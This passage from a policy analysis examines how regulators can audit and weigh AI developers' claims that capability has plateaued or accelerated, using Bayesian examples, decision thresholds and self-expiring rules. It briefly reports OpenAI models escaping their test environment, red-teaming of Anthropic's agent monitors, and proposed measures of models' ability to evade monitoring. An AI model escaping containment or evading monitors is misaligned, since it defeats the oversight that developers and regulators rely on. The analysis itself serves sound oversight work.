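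The developer can also catch up after a pause. Suppose a training run has 60 days to go when an eleven-day pause begins. If the developer adds 22 percent more chips when the run resumes, and the run speeds up in proportion, it will still finish on the original date. An auditor who wants to know whether progress slowed should return a few months later and compare the finish date with the one in the original plan.

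OpenAI's September pause was a response to a containment failure, so it is weak evidence that the company wants to slow progress in general. The changes OpenAI made are easier to verify than the pause. The company reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An auditor could give such an order without warning and time the response.

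A promise to keep holding back is harder to trust than a pause that is already over. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It describes two difficulties that also apply to companies. Intentions can change, for instance when a new chief executive takes over. Power can also shift, so that a penalty that is large today seems trivial later. If a developer put up $1 billion that it would lose by breaking its promise, it would have good reason to keep the promise while breaking it would earn $500 million, but not once a stronger model could earn it $20 billion.

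Patell and Guest suggest that a government might therefore make the promise difficult or impossible to break. A developer could similarly lease its spare chips to other firms for the length of the pause, under contracts it couldn't cancel. That would slow the developer, but it might speed up any rival that rented the chips.

### Secrets, security and cost

Developers object most strongly to revealing trade secrets. This objection is serious here because a claim about returns to a method depends on information about computing and training, which Anthropic gives as examples of what it can't share publicly. Charnock and colleagues add that if a company disclosed a large shift of computing toward internal use, its competitors might respond by speeding up their own research.

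They propose to give the sensitive details only to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements, and to publish relative figures, sometimes after a short delay. Relative figures would be enough for many plateau claims. An auditor could report that a run used eight times the computation of the previous one and produced half the expected improvement, without revealing the number of chips or the recipe. Rivals could still learn something from this about which methods to avoid. And when a developer removes as much as Anthropic did from METR's report, the public has to trust the auditor. A regulator who can read the full version doesn't have to, so confidentiality is a stronger argument against publishing the evidence than against showing it to officials.

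Security is a separate worry, because every additional copy of a secret is another target for thieves. Evaluators who work on the company's own equipment, as METR's do, reduce this risk. California and New York limit which officials can read the reports on internal use and exempt those reports from public records laws. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, argues that states could exchange the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. Evidence about a plateau consists mostly of scores and computing records, so a thief could use it to help a competitor but wouldn't have the model.

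Giving outsiders access can even improve security. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

The direct cost of an audit is small for companies of this size. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work. The main duties in California and New York apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, and New York will also charge those developers the cost of running its office. Thorough elicitation is more expensive because it takes skilled people and a lot of computing. No auditor can afford to repeat a billion-dollar training run, so for the largest runs auditors will have to rely on records and smaller experiments.

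Qualified evaluators are probably scarcer than money. California's draft put off audits until 2030 to give the industry time to grow, while the companies in the White House Accord have until the end of this month to find an auditor. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic's models, but she is clearly right, because a weak tester with full access could still mistake poor elicitation for a plateau.

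The hardest objection to answer is that auditors depend on the companies they check. A developer that wants a plateau confirmed and can choose its auditor has good reason to hire the firm that looks least hard for missing runs, and an evaluator that publishes harsh findings may not be invited back. Two people in the auditing business have made this point about the Accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that without rules, careless firms will undercut careful ones. Both would benefit from rules that favor established auditors, but the incentive they describe is real.

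Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. METR took no payment and publicly disagreed with Anthropic about its threshold, which is some evidence that having access didn't stop METR from criticizing the company. But METR still needed Anthropic's permission for that access. A regulator could remove much of this dependence by choosing the auditor itself, paying it from a fund to which all large developers contribute, and requiring it to report every request that the company refused. Until a government does this, access depends on each company's goodwill. If Anthropic had ended METR's access after the November reports, no American law now in force would have required it to let another evaluator in.

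## What should a regulator do before a claim has been verified?

Regulators will often have to decide before anyone has audited a plateau claim. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the company's cooperation, but an agency may have a deadline next month. Doing nothing is also a decision, because it leaves the existing rules in force. Officials therefore need to estimate roughly how likely the claim is to be true and how likely it would have to be to justify relaxing a rule. The probabilities and payoffs in the examples below are invented, and an agency would have to supply its own.

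### How much a claim should change the odds

Suppose a regulator thinks that 20 of every 100 developers have reached a broad plateau, and that 16 of those 20 (80 percent) say so. Suppose also that 32 of the other 80 (40 percent) claim a plateau because they want lighter rules or have mistaken one disappointing model for a trend. The claim is then true of 16 of the 48 developers who make it, so when a developer claims a plateau, the regulator should raise its estimate that the claim is true from 20 percent to 33 percent.

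Now suppose the regulator counts only claims that pass an audit. Of the 20 developers at a plateau, 14 (70 percent) make the claim and pass, since some have poor records or noisy measurements. Of the other 80, only 4 (5 percent) do. The claim is true for 14 of these 18 developers, so the estimate rises to 78 percent. That estimate already takes the claim into account, so the regulator shouldn't raise it further because the developer made the claim.

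The audit is so much better because it rarely passes a false claim. Halving the share of false claims it passes, from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, would raise the estimate to 88 percent. Increasing the share of real plateaus it confirms from 70 percent to 90 percent would raise the estimate only to 82 percent.

The starting estimate matters just as much. METR and OpenAI published evidence of acceleration in November 2026, so 20 percent looks high for a broad plateau. If the regulator starts at 5 percent, the claim alone raises its estimate to about 10 percent, and an audited claim raises it only to 42 percent.

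### How sure is sure enough?

Let p be the probability that the claim is true. Let B be the benefit of relaxing oversight if it is true, mostly savings on tests and paperwork, and let L be the loss if it is false. Relaxing is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which means that

p > L / (L + B)

Doctors have a version of this rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that Pauker and Kassirer devised it for a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis and can't run more tests. The doctor should treat the patient if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. With L in place of H, the two formulas are the same.

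If L and B are equal, the regulator needs to be more than 50 percent sure, so the audited claim, at 78 percent, is enough. L and B might be equal when the decision is whether to let a developer skip one quarterly report, which the agency can ask for later. If L is four times B, as it might be for disbanding a testing team, the regulator needs to be 80 percent sure, and the audited claim falls just short. The unverified claim, at 33 percent, justifies only steps where L is less than half of B.

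Djulbegovic and colleagues also let patients give harm and benefit different weights. A regulator that minds a dollar of harm twice as much as a dollar of wasted compliance should double L, which raises the threshold from 50 percent to 67 percent. The regulator ought to state this weighting because voters may disagree with it. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting. L is the average loss if the claim is false, so a regulator that reduces L because the claim is probably true counts that probability twice.

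A regulator can also lower the threshold by changing the step it takes. Suppose lighter testing brings a benefit of 1 unit a month if the plateau is real and a loss of 4 units a month if it isn't. Over a year, B is 12 and L is 48, so the threshold is 80 percent. If the relief ends after three months unless a new test shows that capability is still flat, and the test catches every false claim, L falls to 12. B stays at 12, apart from the cost of the test, so the threshold drops to 50 percent. Even a test that missed half of the false claims would lower the threshold to 71 percent, which the audited claim would meet.

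Some steps are harder to reverse than they look. If thieves copy a dangerous model while a test is suspended, the agency can't undo the theft by reinstating the test, even if it does so within a week.

### Reading a claim that nobody has checked

The 40 percent in the example is an average, and a regulator can often get a more accurate estimate by considering who is speaking. If 70 percent of developers that are still progressing would claim a plateau while lobbying against a bill, the claim raises the estimated probability of a plateau only from 20 percent to 22 percent.

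An admission that hurts the speaker deserves more weight. Suppose 20 of 100 developers are at a plateau. Just before selling shares, only 40 percent of those 20 would admit it, and only 10 percent of the other 80 would say the same. Eight developers from each group would then make the statement, so hearing it should raise the estimated chance that a developer is at a plateau from 20 to 50 percent.

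But a statement that hurts the speaker with one audience may please another. Amodei's call to slow down seems to go against the interests of a company that sells AI, but Anthropic had a lead to protect and, as Karpf noted, was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Pachocki's release of OpenAI's loss figures is a more convincing example of a statement against the speaker's interests because it helped competitors, though OpenAI still stood to gain if officials adopted its preferred measure.

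Actions can settle some of these doubts. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on November 30 that Amodei had disclosed a training delay. Because investors usually dislike delays, this is stronger evidence of his stated willingness to hold back than another essay would be, if the company's computing records confirm the delay.

Officials should be careful when several developers say the same thing. Suppose a regulator puts the chance that the whole field has reached a plateau at 20 percent, and three developers then claim that it has. If the regulator treats each claim as independent evidence, its estimate rises to 67 percent, which is enough to relax a rule if wrongly relaxing it would do as much harm as wrongly keeping it. But if all three developers are trying to delay the same bill, the second and third claims add almost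 nothing, and the estimate should stay near 33 percent, where the first claim put it.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as taking agreement for independent corroboration and cites several studies of people doing so. The survey paper *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) treats it as a form of double-counting. No standard discount corrects for it. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) considers financial consultants who draw on the same data and shows that knowing they share a source does not rule out any pattern of correlation between their advice.

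A cautious regulator would count the three claims as one unless each developer provides its own evidence. Bloomberg's 2024 report was stronger evidence than three speeches because it described disappointing models at three competing companies. Chipmakers profit when people expect rapid progress, so a similar admission from one of them would probably add more than a fourth developer's claim.

Regulators should never extend a claim about one method to AI as a whole. Suppose that, after an audit, a regulator puts the probability that pre-training has stalled at 78 percent, and sees only a 10 percent chance that such a stall would stop overall progress. The chance of a broad plateau arising this way is then about 8 percent. Even the narrow claim looks doubtful. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) interpreted OpenAI's figures as overdue confirmation from a closed laboratory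 that pre-training was still improving.

When a developer claims a paradigm shift, a regulator should also ask whether its rules still cover the right thing. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht admits that he doesn't know which technical approach will win, so he can't say whether governments should regulate models, the systems built around them, or the laboratories. Training-compute thresholds, for instance, already miss the gains from inference scaling.

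### Rules that work either way

Officials can avoid much of this guesswork by choosing rules that make sense whether or not progress has slowed.

| Policy | If progress has stopped | If progress continues |
|---|---|---|
| Standing reports | They cost some staff time and help confirm the plateau | They record the rise before anyone thinks to ask |
| Capability thresholds | No new model reaches them | Stricter duties begin when a model does |
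| Relief that lapses unless renewed | The developer renews it with fresh evidence | It ends without a vote |
| Automatic restoration | Nothing sets it off | The old rule comes back |
| A speed limit | Nobody comes near it | It holds back the fastest developer |

Europe already has standing reports. OpenAI told both the EU's AI Office and the public that its models had escaped their test environment in July 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The article's subtitle, "If We're Lucky", suggests that Europe can't count on such reports. The article also cites assessments that US state laws may be poorly equipped for similar events.

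Incident reports do little to reveal a steady rise in capability, so a regulator would also want regularly reported figures. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, names two things to watch in 2027: AI's share of the work of developing new models, and whether people are getting better at monitoring AI systems.

Voluntary controls are a poor substitute for mandatory ones. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms of the White House Accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that polices itself can decide in private that progress has slowed and cut back its own testing without having to persuade an official.

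A great advantage of thresholds based on measured capability is that developers avoid new duties if progress really does plateau, without anyone having to declare a plateau. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed a law of roughly this kind. It would cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and use revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers.

The measure has to fit the danger, though. A limit on pre-training loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan would add three measures: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer would find it harder to look weak on all the measures at once, but the agency would have more tests to run.

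Regulators can easily overlook what happens when the agency can't finish its evaluations in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, would have to evaluate each leading model before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. If five models arrived in a quarter and CAISI could finish only three evaluations, two would be released untested. Requiring developers to wait for the evaluation would let an understaffed agency delay harmless products for months. A reasonable compromise would be to allow the release but require the stricter safeguards until the evaluation is complete.

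When relief expires by default, the party that wants it has to do the work of renewing it. EU rules on hazardous substances in electronics have long worked this way. A manufacturer that can't find a substitute for lead in a component may get an exemption, which lasts at most five years for most products, and must apply for renewal 18 months before it ends. The manufacturer's position resembles a plateau claim, since it is saying that a technical problem has no solution yet. But the exemption stays in force while the European Commission considers the application, and some lead exemptions due to end in July 2021 were still in force four years later. An AI regulator should let relief expire on the set date even if a renewal application is still pending.

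The relief could also end when a model reaches a certain score. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares two ways of pacing AI and notes that each fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. Likewise, a six-month limit fixes how long the relief lasts but not how far capability rises, while a limit of five index points does the reverse. Ending the relief at whichever limit came first would guard against both a sudden jump in capability and a developer that kept postponing the test.

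A legislature that wants a rule to return automatically has to name the condition in advance. FT中文网's *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty* mentions American state laws on abortion, Medicaid and rent control that take effect only if another event occurs. Several states, for example, will end their expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, if the federal government pays less than 90 percent of the cost. That percentage is public, but outsiders can't look up the score of a developer's best internal model, so a law with an AI trigger would also have to require developers to report those scores.

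The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows how much it matters what happens by default when decision-makers can't agree. If a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions, which came back in September 2025 over Russian and Chinese objections. A legislature that had relaxed AI testing could use the same rule, so that the tests would resume if a committee could not agree.

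Some triggers for bringing rules into force would work badly in a plateau. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that certain rules should take effect only once AI tools can automate compliance with them, which would make regulation cheaper, especially for small firms. But if AI stopped improving just short of that point, the rules would never take effect, even though existing models could still do harm.

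*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes the most ambitious case for a policy that doesn't rely on what firms say. In their model, a firm knows at least as much as the regulator about whether a technology is dangerous, and is more willing to take risks than the public would like. Both learn more as the technology grows and as time passes, but nobody can reverse its growth. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It sets that speed as the firm's limit and revises the limit as it learns.

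This limit provably gives the public the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm privately knows. A firm that goes slower than the limit does so because waiting may bring bad news in time to stop, and on average that caution never leaves the public worse off than if the regulator had set the pace itself. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the policy midway, so it doesn't need the binding promises that factory regulators couldn't make.

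A speed limit would make many plateau claims irrelevant. A cap of ten index points every six months would not affect a developer whose progress had really slowed to two, but it would constrain one that was lying. Enforcement is hard because the regulator has to measure internal models to know how fast a developer is progressing. The result also depends on firms being biased toward speed, since a firm that slowed down to protect a monopoly could leave the public worse off. Speed limits also have support inside the industry. In November, Amodei listed five principles for legislation: speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing.

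### Acting on a developer's word, or ignoring it

Waiting for proof can sometimes do more harm than acting on a claim that turns out to be false. When Anthropic disclosed the flaws that Claude Mythos had found, defenders who insisted on an audit first would have left their systems vulnerable for weeks, while acting on a false alarm would only have wasted some work. Legislation takes even longer. A November 2024 essay in Transformer warned that lawmakers might act too late if they waited for a clear danger sign and then took another 24 months to pass a law. At the rate Epoch AI measured, 14 index points a year, capability would rise by 28 points in that time, more than the difference between GPT-4o and o3. The essay also called it premature to write specific if-then rules into law, because nobody yet knew enough about which abilities to test for.

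Regulators can usually wait for a plateau claim to be verified, but sometimes they have to decide sooner. An agency might have to choose this month whether to sign a contract for a laboratory big enough to test much larger models. A claim that raised its estimate of the probability of a plateau from 20 to 33 percent wouldn't justify abandoning the laboratory, though it might justify paying a little extra for the right to cancel. And if officials never responded to developers' claims, a truthful developer would have no reason to tell them early that a method had failed.

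The best argument for ignoring plateau claims is that acting on them makes them less reliable. Once developers see that a claim brings lighter rules, more of them will make it. If the share of still-progressing developers that claim a plateau rises from 40 percent to 75 percent, a claim raises the regulator's estimate of the chance that a developer has plateaued only from 20 percent to 21 percent.

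This argument is persuasive when it comes to regulatory relief, but a regulator can still use an unverified claim to decide what to check. If announcing a plateau leads only to a request for training records, a developer with something to hide gains little from the announcement, and a truthful developer gets a chance to prove its claim.

Whatever the agency decides, it should write down its reasons. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that institutions act on the best evidence available, state their uncertainties, monitor the results and revise their controls. In August 2025 Sacks warned that the situation "could change", but he named no measurement or date that would prompt a reassessment. In a useful note, the agency would state, for instance, that it put the chance of a plateau at 30 percent, why it did so, and which result in March would change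 its mind.

### When developers say progress is fast

The same arithmetic applies to claims of rapid progress, except that the decision is whether to tighten oversight. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that progress has sharply accelerated. Suppose also that a developer raising money would claim this 90 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent of the time if it weren't. The claim then raises the regulator's estimate only to 27 percent.

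Weak evidence of rapid progress may still be enough to justify extra testing. If the testing would prevent three times as much harm when progress is fast as it would waste when it isn't, it is justified once the probability of fast progress exceeds 25 percent. Equally weak evidence of a plateau wouldn't justify less testing, because testing too little would do more harm than testing too much. This doesn't imply that people who predict rapid progress are more honest. A measure that would do as much harm if unnecessary as good if needed, such as a long halt to training, would still require a probability above 50 percent.

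By this standard, Amodei's September statement that AI was advancing "drastically faster" was weak evidence, and support from Altman and Musk added little because they also had investors to impress. METR's November report was much stronger evidence. OpenAI's loss figures came from a different company and supported the same conclusion. Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's unreleased model out of their calculation, so the sevenfold acceleration they found doesn't depend on a model outsiders can't use.

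But that sevenfold figure describes pre-training loss, and METR's best estimate for the improvement in Anthropic's models was about twofold. An official who cited "seven times faster" to justify an emergency shutdown would repeat the 2024 mistake in the opposite direction by treating one method as the whole of AI. Emergency restrictions should also lapse unless new tests support them, because an agency can be as slow to withdraw a needless rule as to restore a useful one.
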